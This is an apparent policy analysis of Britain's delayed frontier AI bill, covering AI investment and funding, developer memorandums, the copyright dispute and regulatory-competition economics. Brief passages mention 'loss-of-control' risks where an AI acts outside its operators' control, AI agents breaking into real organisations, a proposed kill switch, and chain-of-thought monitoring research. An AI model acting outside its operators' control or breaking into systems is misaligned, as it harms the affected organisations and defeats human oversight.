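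Britain can act while it seeks an international agreement. The Commons committee's proposals include both a British bill and an international convention, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, suggested that Britain should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here", ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A compact without legal force would leave such decisions to Anthropic. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act.

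### From opportunity first to control first

Burnham's language in November was very different from the government's in 2025. In January 2025 ministers published Clifford's plan for growth, and in February they removed "safety" from AISI's name. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) saw the new name as part of an international turn towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. At the G7 summit that June, leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" and largely passed over the governance of frontier models.

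Narayan still welcomed that turn in February 2026, just after returning from an AI summit in New Delhi. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which the previous government hosted, was an "insular, elite conversation" in which about 250 people discussed "super long-term risk". In Delhi, he said, 250,000 people had talked about the benefits and harms of AI in their daily lives. Nine months later his prime minister made one of those long-term risks the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency.

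When Burnham took office in July, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. In September he acknowledged "risks to national security" after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI ending the human species within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Late in November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

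Policy changed much less. In a 2025 letter about AISI, Kyle, then the technology secretary, had already warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". Burnham still spoke of AI's "huge potential" and wanted to get the most from it. Both men relied on AISI to examine frontier models with their developers' agreement. In the Budget, the government also put another £500 million towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street.

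Ministers could be right to wait if four conditions hold. Businesses and the public would have to trust AI because of AISI's tests and the existing regulators. Developers would have to keep giving AISI access and act on its findings even when this cost them money. Companies that invest in Britain would have to give it a say in how they build their models, as well as bringing jobs and data centres. And a law passed now would have to achieve so little abroad, or drive away so much investment, that Britain would lose little safety by waiting for the G20.

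## What Britain has offered developers and what it has gained

Ministers have reason to fear losing frontier developers only if Britain has gained something from them. The government has announced large sums for AI since January 2025, but most of the public money goes to computers, research, start-ups and defences against misuse. The government has mainly offered frontier developers government customers, close contact with ministers, and help with electricity and planning. AI funding totals also mix money that has been announced, committed and spent. A minister may announce a sum long before it is committed through a contract or an investment, and longer still before anyone spends it.

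### Sites and computing power

AI Growth Zones are areas where the government helps companies get power and planning approval for data centres. It chose Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters, for the first zone. By January 2026 it had named four more, in South Wales, North Wales, the North East of England and Lanarkshire. The North East and Lanarkshire zones also offer discounted energy.

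Each zone receives only £5 million of targeted public money, to encourage local use of AI. In its January 2026 progress report, the UK government claimed £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs in return. Most of that is still to come, since ministers listed taking the zones "from designation to delivery" among their remaining tasks, and companies can pause or cancel data centres they have announced. The government also counted £68 billion of investment pledged since January 2025, but that figure probably includes the zones, so adding the two would count the same investment twice.

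At Culham the government wanted a private partner whose data centre would benefit the local area, the authority's nuclear fusion work and the country's AI infrastructure. It could have set the same conditions for a data centre that served a bank.

The clearest example of what the government has already spent money on is public computing. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol began operating in July 2025 and gives researchers, businesses and start-ups free computing time. Britain's AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), and the government has committed £2 billion towards a target of 420 exaflops by 2030. It has also promised £750 million for a national supercomputer linked to a data centre in Edinburgh.

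In June 2026 Liz Kendall announced a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan. *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026) reported that it included £750 million for a national AI supercomputer by 2030 and £400 million for advanced chips. That summer the government committed £150 million of the chip money to inference chips, which run models after training. It is unclear how much of the £1.1 billion was new money, because the supercomputer may be the Edinburgh machine relabelled, and Koopman described the £400 million both as separate from the £750 million and as part of it.

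Frontier developers have far more computing power than the British state can offer them. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reported that Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year. That is about £9 billion, over four times what Britain has committed to public computing for the rest of the decade. Kendall accepted the gap in January 2026, saying of data centres that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", as The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reported.

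### The Sovereign AI Unit

Kendall launched the Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a British self-driving technology company. The venture capitalist James Wise chairs the unit, which has up to £500 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government’s £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026). Policymakers created it because they worried that promising British companies sell themselves early or move abroad for lack of money and customers, as City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’* (2026) explained.

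The unit buys shares in young companies, usually for £1 million to £10 million and on the same terms as private investors, according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*. It also offers support that private investors cannot. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lists this support in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*: up to a million hours of GPU time for each start-up, visa decisions within a working day, ten free visas for research staff and help in winning government contracts. A million hours would run 1,000 chips for about six weeks, which is valuable to a small company with a specialised model but far too little to challenge OpenAI.

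The first equity investment went to Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, and six other start-ups received computing time. By September the unit had backed eleven companies, according to *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026), a Datatech Times trade article based on figures from the data company Tracxn. Even if all eleven had received the largest usual investment, the total would be £110 million, about a fifth of the unit's budget. The true figure may well be lower, since some companies received computing time instead of money.

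In November the unit and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a chip designer with offices in London and Bristol. The funding round raised more than £500 million and valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). At that valuation, £10 million would buy less than 0.2% of Fractile. The other investors included CapitalG, a fund belonging to Google's parent company. Later that month the unit and the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund backed Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

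Small shareholdings can earn taxpayers a profit but give ministers little control. Callosum, Fractile and Agon don't develop frontier models, but the investments may still give the government an indirect reason to stay on good terms with the companies that do. A firm like Fractile needs customers that run AI on a huge scale, and frontier developers are among the biggest.

### The memorandums with developers

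DSIT has signed memorandums of understanding, which set out shared intentions, with several AI companies. Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the first such memorandum with a frontier developer in February 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore the use of AI in public services, secure the supply chain for advanced AI and share Anthropic's data on how people use its models. They also agreed to continue Anthropic's research with AISI into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems.

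Five months later, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) was worded more loosely. OpenAI and the government would work together to understand and reduce risks, and this work "may include" a programme for sharing technical information with AISI and joint safety research. OpenAI might also take part in the growth zones.

These two memorandums contain no ordinary safety conditions. Neither company promised to submit a model to AISI before release, report an incident or delay a launch if AISI found a danger. Both documents are voluntary and not legally binding, so either company could stop cooperating without breaking any obligation.

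The same is true of the agreement with Google DeepMind, which Kendall signed in December 2025 and also involved no financial commitments, according to DSIT (2025). The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum between AISI and the company. Their researchers would share data, publish together and study how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This gives AISI's scientists more to work with but no veto. Google DeepMind also planned an automated laboratory in Britain to develop new superconducting materials, according to UKTN's *Google DeepMind to open automated lab in expanded UK partnership* (2025). An earlier agreement with the chipmaker NVIDIA mainly concerned AI in communications networks, according to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA* (2025).

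The developers gained a large customer. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which would begin by helping people find work, according to Anthropic. Their memorandum had left procurement decisions open, so the contract was not part of the original agreement. Civil servants using Redbox, a government tool for summarising and drafting documents, could choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators who depend on a company's tools may be more inclined to favour it, but noted that ministers remained free to buy from someone else.

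Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told MPs in April 2026 that people with an interest in selling AI infrastructure dominated the advice DSIT received. He wanted the American companies in Britain but thought ministers exaggerated what they could do for the economy. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he described work with South Cambridgeshire council on planning tools that cost about £20,000. Four months later, he said, "there were big announcements that Google is going to solve planning across the country". Lawrence has an interest of his own as chief scientist of an AI company, but his example shows that Britain can get some benefits from AI without a deal with a frontier developer.

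### The technology deal with the United States

In the AI section of the Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025, the British and American governments promised to promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models" from both countries, explore secure AI infrastructure together and train workers. They also wanted AISI and its American counterpart to develop standards for testing models and to exchange staff, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. The export promise favours the United States, which has much more of that stack to sell.

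In December 2025 DSIT credited the deal with helping secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in November alone. That total covers technology in general, and ministers did not show how much of it companies would have invested anyway. Later in December the United States suspended work on the deal over wider trade disputes with Britain. The partnership did not guarantee access to American models either, since Byrne complained seven months later that the United States had delayed some of them. So even if Britain had held off regulation to protect the deal, it would still have been exposed to American decisions unrelated to frontier AI rules.

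### The October 2026 Budget

John Healey, the chancellor, announced a package of AI measures on 24 October, four days before his Budget. The sums below come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Measure | Public money |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical computer systems | £70 million |
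| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million |
| Local AI partnerships with mayors | £30 million |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | £23 million |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18 million |
| Prize for AI that solves common problems | £15 million |

These add up to £621 million, which matches the "£600m+" in press coverage. The £500 million that Downing Street later cited covers some of the same things, so adding the two totals would count some money twice. The government has announced all of this money and will spend it over the coming years.

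Two-thirds of the package goes to biosecurity, AISI and cyber defence. About a quarter goes to British companies and their future staff through the sovereign AI measures, the chip academy and the prize. Almost none of it subsidises frontier developers. According to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, Ben Spencer, the Conservatives' technology spokesman on AI, responded that "AI is built by business, not Government" and asked ministers to cut burdens on firms and fix delays in grid connections. But he too wanted AISI to keep its advance access to models.

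### The biosecurity laboratory

The AI Biosecurity Lab is the part of the package that most involves frontier developers. It will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. News organisations gave very different figures for its cost. Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* combined public money and company contributions. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* also mentioned £200 million of investment in the lab, and Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, gave the sums in euros.

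According to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the government will provide £100 million for the lab. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits let the lab use a company's models without paying, so they may cost the company much less than their face value. The other £65 million in the government's £165 million initiative is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures outside the lab.

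Google DeepMind will contribute research and hopes to offer access to its models, as will Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI for biology. The lab is to be an independent non-profit that none of these companies will own, but it will rely on them for the models at the centre of its work. This gives the government a new reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic. Reid reported that Clifford, who wrote the 2025 plan, welcomed the lab in his role as Anthropic's head of international affairs.

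### Whether Britain is a maker

In October 2026 Reuters described Britain as home to no major AI developer, which is true only if a developer's home is where its owners are. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and does much of its work in Britain. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2017 review behind Britain's first AI strategy, told MPs that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis "had to sell to Google" but had stayed in Britain. Britain benefits from the company's research, its salaries and the engineers it trains. But Google's parent company owns DeepMind and can decide where it expands, while the British state has no shares in it and only a voluntary agreement with it.

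Ministers have even less influence over the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. These offices can bring highly paid jobs and regular contact with officials, but the parent companies make the decisions about training and releasing models, and the British government owns no part of either company.

Britain does have companies that train advanced models for particular purposes. Wayve, worth £6.6 billion, builds AI that drives cars, and Synthesia and ElevenLabs make AI video and speech. Foreign money is important here too. Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia, SoftBank and Microsoft invested in Wayve's $1 billion funding round in 2024. The Datatech Times reported that only three of the ten best-funded companies in Britain's "sovereign AI stack" clearly fitted that description. Such companies can still be useful to Britain, but this makes ownership a poor test of who controls the technology.

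The state's own holdings are more modest and consist of public supercomputers, minority stakes in start-ups, and publicly funded research. Two new university-based laboratories, which look for cheaper ways to build AI, will each initially receive about £8 million from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. UKRI acknowledged that Britain could not win by outspending the largest technology companies. In October 2026 MPs on the Public Accounts Committee called UKRI "far too cautious" about taking shares in companies it supports (Koopman, 2026, *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog*). British universities produce more new companies for their research money than American ones, but the British companies struggle to raise enough to grow.

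By Clifford's three tests, Britain hosts a frontier company but does not own it, earns wages and taxes from the industry but little of the profit, and can influence how developers build their models only when they agree to listen. It is stronger in chip design, specialised models and testing. Bloomberg's Reid called the strategy an attempt to act as an "honest broker" that monitors the technology while Britain lags behind on the models.

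### What Britain could lose

If frontier developers left, Britain's greatest loss would be the researchers at Google DeepMind, though some might stay and start companies. The biosecurity lab could lose its credits and AISI its access to models, although developers could provide both without offices in London. Public services could keep using American models, which developers already sell across borders, unless a developer stopped supplying Britain altogether.

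The stake is therefore real but smaller than the investment totals suggest. The £28.2 billion for growth zones is mostly for data centres that could serve many customers, and the £500 million fund supports companies outside the scope of the frontier bill. Ministers may still act on the totals, since they use them to show that their AI policy is working.

Smaller companies may be more likely to leave. Joshua Reynolds, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the April hearing that one in three leaders of British AI companies in a 2025 DSIT study were considering a move abroad, mostly to the United States. Lawrence warned him to be careful about who counted as an AI leader. Most of the people surveyed would have had no new duties under the frontier bill anyway.

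## Why the frontier bill was postponed

Ministers never announced that they had dropped the frontier bill. They postponed it repeatedly from early 2025, each time describing a slightly different bill or giving a slightly different reason. The critics' argument holds only if ministers delayed partly to attract developers. If they delayed only because of a dispute over copyright, or because they did not know what to put in the bill, Britain is a poor example of competition for investment discouraging regulation.

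### The first postponement

In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within the next year, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, understood that the bill was coming soon. The government's January 2025 response to Clifford's plan fitted that timetable, because it scheduled the consultation for spring 2025.

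At this stage the bill was mainly about compulsory testing. It would have made AI companies submit large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, to AISI, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Such a law has to settle which models it covers, how long before release developers must submit them, how much of each model testers can examine, and whether anyone can stop a release if testers find a danger. Ministers had published no draft answering these questions when Starmer left office in July 2026, so nobody outside the government could judge how much the tests would have cost developers or improved safety.

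On 10 February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, the science minister, Lord Vallance, told peers that ministers were still refining their proposals to make sure they were "future-proofed" (Hansard, 2025). The next day he promised Onwurah's committee a consultation on a bill that would deal only with frontier AI and put AISI on a statutory footing, but he could not give a timetable (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Science Minister*, 2025). Jon Pearce, a Labour MP, asked whether drafting had changed after Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Vallance replied, almost seven months after the King's Speech, that "there is no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what it might look like. He did not say whether Trump's decision had affected those discussions, and the senior official beside him had nothing to add.

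Within weeks the Guardian published the account that critics rely on most. It reported that ministers had hoped to introduce the bill before Christmas 2024 but would now wait until at least the summer of 2025. City AM, relaying the story, attributed it to three unnamed Labour sources. They said ministers were rethinking their approach because the Trump administration opposed regulation, and were reluctant to risk discouraging investment in AI, particularly by American companies. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's note of 6 March, added that the bill might not appear at all. City AM and Lewis Silkin both relied on the Guardian, so neither independently confirms its report.

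Onwurah told the Guardian on the record that her committee had asked Vallance whether the lack of a bill was a response to Elon Musk's and JD Vance's criticism of Europe's approach, TechRepublic reported. Vance, the American vice-president, had complained of "excessive regulation" in his Paris speech.

On 29 April the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked whether ministers planned to legislate on AI in 2025. Vallance again said that they were committed to a law and were refining it, according to Hansard. *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the bill had been narrowed to cover only artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or far exceed people at most intellectual work. It would leave out everything that existing regulators dealt with. No developer had built such a system, so the bill might have applied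 to nobody at first unless it also covered companies working towards one.

### The wider bill of June 2025

By then Parliament was arguing about copyright. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, images and music, much of it owned by people who have not given permission. The government had consulted on letting developers use such work unless its owner opted out. Peers tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to impose copyright duties on developers, and the bill went back and forth between the two Houses.

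On 22 May 2025 Kyle told MPs he had thought an opt-out could bring the two sides together but now accepted that it could not, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. He also said the complexity of the law and creators' concerns called for care, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). The government kept the duties peers had proposed out of the bill, and on 6 June Kyle announced a cross-party working group on AI and copyright, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed*.

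That month Kyle postponed the frontier bill again. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, quoting him from the Guardian, reported that he would introduce a broader AI bill covering safety and copyright in the next parliamentary session. The Guardian's unnamed sources thought the King's Speech that opens the session could come in May 2026, so the bill was at least a year away.

This made the bill much harder to pass. The 2024 version would have bound a small number of developers. The new one would also have had to settle a dispute between AI companies and people who earn their living from writing, music or film. A speaker in the Commons debates on the data bill, which Westminster Brief also reproduces, cited the Digital Economy Act of 2010 as a discouraging precedent. That act went through a White Paper and both Houses, but was so controversial that most of it never took effect.

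Vallance continued to defend the existing arrangements. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records him writing on 23 June that AI was "not unregulated" and that existing regulators should deal with the vast majority of systems at the point of use. On 21 July, almost a year after Kyle had promised the consultation "shortly", Holmes asked when it would open, according to Hansard. In September Liz Kendall replaced Kyle, and PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* urged her to deliver what he had promised.

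### The 2026 session and the change of prime minister

The next session opened in May 2026 without the bill. Ministers offered the Regulating for Growth Bill instead.

The government's explanation also changed. In 2025 Vallance said that a frontier bill was coming but needed more work. By early 2026 Leong and Narayan both left open whether Britain needed a frontier law. Leong had told peers that ministers were undecided about which layers of AI to regulate.

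Burnham succeeded Starmer in July. By the autumn the government had abolished DSIT, which had been in charge of both the frontier bill and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over the cyber bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In September a legal commentary on Mondaq found no progress on an AI bill under Burnham. It described a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligence, which lacked government support, as the most significant step on AI safety.

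The same commentary expected the next King's Speech in late 2027 at the earliest. A frontier law is still possible before then, because a government can introduce a bill that the King's Speech did not mention.

### The cyber bill as a substitute

MPs and peers tried to put parts of the missing law into the cyber bill. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch", a power for ministers to shut down AI systems or data centres that posed a catastrophic risk. His amendment would have required operators of British data centres to install shutdown equipment and rehearse shutdowns regularly, though they could have challenged a decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs backed it, including John McDonnell on the Labour left and the Conservative former science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Clement-Jones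 made a similar proposal in the Lords in September, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

Tarassenko tabled three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, two years after Kyle promised the institute a legal basis. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience because he thought the bill covered too few sectors.

The government rejected both the kill switch and the single regulator, but it was willing to enlarge the bill in other ways and proposed 64 amendments of its own. Holmes said these would let ministers require companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance. A shortage of parliamentary time therefore cannot fully explain why AISI still had no statutory basis.

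The further amendments that Narayan promised on 12 October would cover incident reporting and "loss-of-control" risks, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, ITPro reported, but he proposed no power to stop them. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". Ministers had faced the same problem of definition with the frontier bill.

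The government tabled its AI clause a week later. Smith complained that it came at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine the clause. The Lords added it to the bill, and MPs had debated the amended bill by late November. According to Miller, the break-in at Hugging Face was widely seen as the reason for the change.

The Starmer government's planned frontier bill would have sent a model to AISI regardless of who its customers were or whether it had caused trouble. The clause is therefore not a late version of that bill on either Smith's reading or Miller's.

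### Five possible explanations

The Guardian's sources, ministers and outside commentators have offered four explanations for the delay between them. The changes of minister suggest a fifth.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were true | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing investment | Ministers avoid duties that could make developers leave or cancel projects | Unnamed Labour sources |
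| Pressure from Washington, or deference to it | The delay begins after Trump takes office, and other British AI policies shift with it | The same unnamed sources; academics and commentators, by inference |
| The copyright dispute | The bill stalls when the dispute does | Kyle, by name |
| Doubt about what to legislate | Ministers keep changing the bill's scope | Vallance and Leong, by name |
| Political turnover | Delays follow changes of minister or department | Inference from the dates |

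The copyright explanation comes from a named source and fits the June 2025 postponement well. Kyle widened the bill within weeks of admitting that his preferred solution to the copyright dispute had failed. But the bill had already slipped by then. When Vallance gave evidence on 11 February, he discussed copyright in answer to a separate question about the creative industries and did not connect it with the frontier bill. Ministers could also have kept the two subjects apart, as they had in 2024. The dispute explains why the bill grew, and may help to explain why it did not return in 2026, but it cannot have caused the first delay. Kyle may have welcomed a wider bill because it gave him more time, though there is no direct evidence of this.

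Turnover also came too late to explain the postponements. Starmer, Kyle and Vallance, who made the promise, were all still in their jobs when the government postponed the bill twice in 2025. Later changes may have made the bill harder to revive, because Kendall and Narayan inherited someone else's commitment and the civil servants who had worked on it lost their department. But a new minister can also restart a stalled bill, as PoliticsHome hoped Kendall would. Burnham had the same opportunity and could have cited the summer's incidents as justification, but he chose to seek an international agreement first.

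### Doubt about what to legislate

Ministers' statements support this explanation best. In less than a year they described a bill for the most powerful models, one for models that did not yet exist, and one that also covered copyright. Vallance told MPs that predictions for artificial general intelligence ranged from a year or two to more than a decade. He warned that over-regulating a fast-moving technology would "kill" it, but that regulating too late would also be a problem. He also thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that more than a handful of companies would build large language models. If so, a law for a small number of developers would have been harder to draft than Kyle had suggested in 2024.

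Doubt explains why there was no finished bill, but not why there was no consultation, since governments consult partly to resolve such doubts. On copyright, ministers published a preferred option, heard the objections and changed their minds. On frontier AI, they could have asked which models a law should cover without knowing the answer. Either they did not think the matter urgent, or they had some other reason not to consult the public.

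### Investment or Washington

Fear of losing investment and deference to Washington are the hardest explanations to tell apart. The same unnamed people reported both, and the investment they had in mind was largely American. A minister in early 2025 could easily have seen annoying the White House and deterring American companies as a single risk.

The timing suggests that the bill was postponed because of the change of administration in Washington. Ministers had wanted AI investment since July 2024, and on the day they published Clifford's plan for attracting it, they also promised to consult on frontier legislation. Trump took office a week later. By 11 February Vallance had no timetable for the bill, and by early March the press was reporting a delay until at least the summer. Ministers wanted investment throughout, so that alone cannot explain the change. Investment might still have been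 the reason Trump's arrival mattered, if ministers thought that lighter rules in the United States would make British rules drive away more investors.

British policy moved towards Washington's in other ways that February. Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and ministers took "safety" out of AISI's name. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* noted that the media had described the change as part of an effort to align with Trump's administration and avoid tariffs. That explanation is an inference from several similar decisions, and ministers may have had separate reasons for each.

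Showing that the United States pressured Britain would take evidence that American officials asked it to hold the bill back. Vance complained in public about Europe's rules, but neither Onwurah nor the accounts of the Guardian's report mentioned a private request. For deference, it would be enough to show that British ministers guessed what Washington would dislike.

Vallance's evidence suggests a milder motive than fear of larger powers. He told MPs it was "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely bespoke rules, and that Britain was working closely with the EU and the United States on harmonisation. A minister who believed this might wait to see what larger powers did.

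Ministers' choices in 2026 offer another test of whether they feared losing investment or wanted to please Washington. If they feared losing investment, they would avoid a location rule, which binds only companies operating in the country. A market rule binds anyone supplying customers in the country and would fall mainly on American companies, so ministers would avoid it if they wanted to please Washington. They rejected Sobel's kill switch, a location rule for British data centres. But they tabled their own clause, which on Smith's reading could reach developers anywhere in the world, while Trump was still dismissing the need for guardrails.

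This pattern fits fear of losing investment better than deference to Washington, but the evidence is thin. Mondaq's commentary raised a different objection to a kill switch, that it would work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it. American companies have little to object to if Miller is right that the clause only lets ministers gather information after an incident. By October, AI agents had also broken into real organisations, which could have persuaded ministers to act regardless of what they had feared in 2025.

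By then the Trump administration had also blocked testing bodies outside the United States from advanced American models for a time, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By October AISI was testing such models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers who wanted to keep that access had reason to avoid offending Washington, regardless of American investment in Britain. But concern about access cannot explain the delay of early 2025, when Vallance told MPs that AISI was carrying on exactly as before.

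## How competition for investment can discourage regulation

The Guardian's unnamed sources said ministers were afraid of losing American investment. Economists have studied that fear since the 1970s, mostly in arguments about tax. Their work grew into a theory of regulatory competition, in which states set their rules to attract or keep mobile companies and capital. Under this theory, a government may want strict rules, and have voters who want them too, and still decide against them because other governments might not follow. Competition could therefore discourage regulation even when ministers are neither weak nor captured.

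### The lesson from tax

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates described local officials who keep taxes low to attract business and therefore spend too little on public services. When they consider building a school, for example, they count the investment that a higher tax would drive away as part of its cost. *Theories of Tax Competition*, Wilson's survey of the field, explains that when every government does this, none gains an advantage and all their residents end up worse off.

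Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, built a formal model of the problem. Many identical districts share a fixed amount of capital, which investors can move freely. Each district taxes the capital within its borders to pay for services. It is too small to affect the return that investors earn nationally, so it expects some capital to leave if it raises its tax. Wilson wrote the point at which the government stops spending as:

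MB = MC / (1 − τε)

MB is the value that residents put on one more unit of services, and MC is what that unit costs. τ is the tax as a share of the total cost of using capital, and ε is the percentage by which firms cut their use of capital when that cost rises by 1%. If τ is 0.2 and ε is 1, MB is 1.25 times MC, so the government stops spending even though the next £1 would bring residents £1.25 of benefit.

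All the districts end up setting the same tax, which lowers investors' returns everywhere, so no capital moves. Each government still reduces services because it fears that capital will leave, a reasonable fear given what it assumes about the others. Anyone who looked for departing companies in this model would find none, and might wrongly conclude that competition had no effect.

Wilson's survey also shows that losing capital hurts a district only if the capital brings in more than it costs to serve, so Britain's fear of losing a laboratory should depend on how much more the laboratory contributes than it costs the state. Governments also stop underspending if they can raise money without driving out capital, for example through a fixed tax on each resident. Similarly, a state that can attract developers with visas, sites and computing time has less need to attract them with weak rules.

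Another economist, Charles Tiebout, argued in 1956 that competition between governments is healthy because households can choose among districts as shoppers choose among shops. Later economists extended the idea to firms. The argument holds only if a government's choices do not harm or benefit people elsewhere. Frontier AI does not meet that condition, because a dangerous model can hurt people in a country its developer has left.

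### Two states and one industry

A small example shows how the same logic applies to safety rules. Suppose two states share mobile investment worth 10, with 5 in each when their rules match. A state that regulates alone loses a share *d* of its 5 to the other. Each state's rules are worth 2 to its own people and 2 to people in the other state, since accidents cross borders. One state's total then depends on both governments' choices:

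| | Other state regulates | Other state does not |
|---|---|---|
| This state regulates | 9 | 7 − 5*d* |
| This state does not | 7 + 5*d* | 5 |

A state that regulates gains 2 and loses 5*d*, whatever the other state does, so neither regulates when *d* is greater than 0.4. If *d* is 0.5, a state that regulates alone ends up with 4.5 and its rival with 9.5. Each state gets 5 when neither regulates, but would get 9 if both did.

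When deciding whether to adopt rules, each state ignores the benefit of 2 that they would bring to the other state. It also ignores that the investment it loses goes to the other state, so the two together lose nothing when a company moves between them.

The share *d* is also only what ministers expect. If they believe a law would drive away half of the investment, they will not pass it, even if it would really drive away only a tenth. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes this possibility as a "political drag effect".

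The example assumes that a rule keeps its full value after some developers leave. If developers who leave escape the rule, its value to both states shrinks as it covers fewer of them. A state that regulates alone then gets 7 − 7*d*, and a state that refuses to match its rival's rules gets 7 + 3*d*. A state will therefore regulate alone only if *d* is below about 0.29, but will match the other's rules if *d* is below about 0.67. Between those figures, each state would regulate if it were sure the other would. An agreement like Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact could then work without penalties, because neither state would gain by breaking it. Above 0.67, both would be tempted to break it.

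Competition over national security may also discourage regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments say they support responsible AI but put off real constraints because they think they are in a race with national security at stake. This describes the United States and China better than Britain, which is far from leading the race. But it could make American officials less willing to join an agreement, and Britain's decision depends partly on theirs.

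### The position of a middle power

Britain has fewer frontier developers than either state in the example, so it might seem freer to regulate. Suppose it hosts developers worth 1 while its rival hosts 9. A British rule that covers only resident developers would benefit Britain less than in the earlier example, say by 0.4. If only a tenth of the resident investment left, Britain would lose 0.1, less than it gained from the rule, and should regulate.

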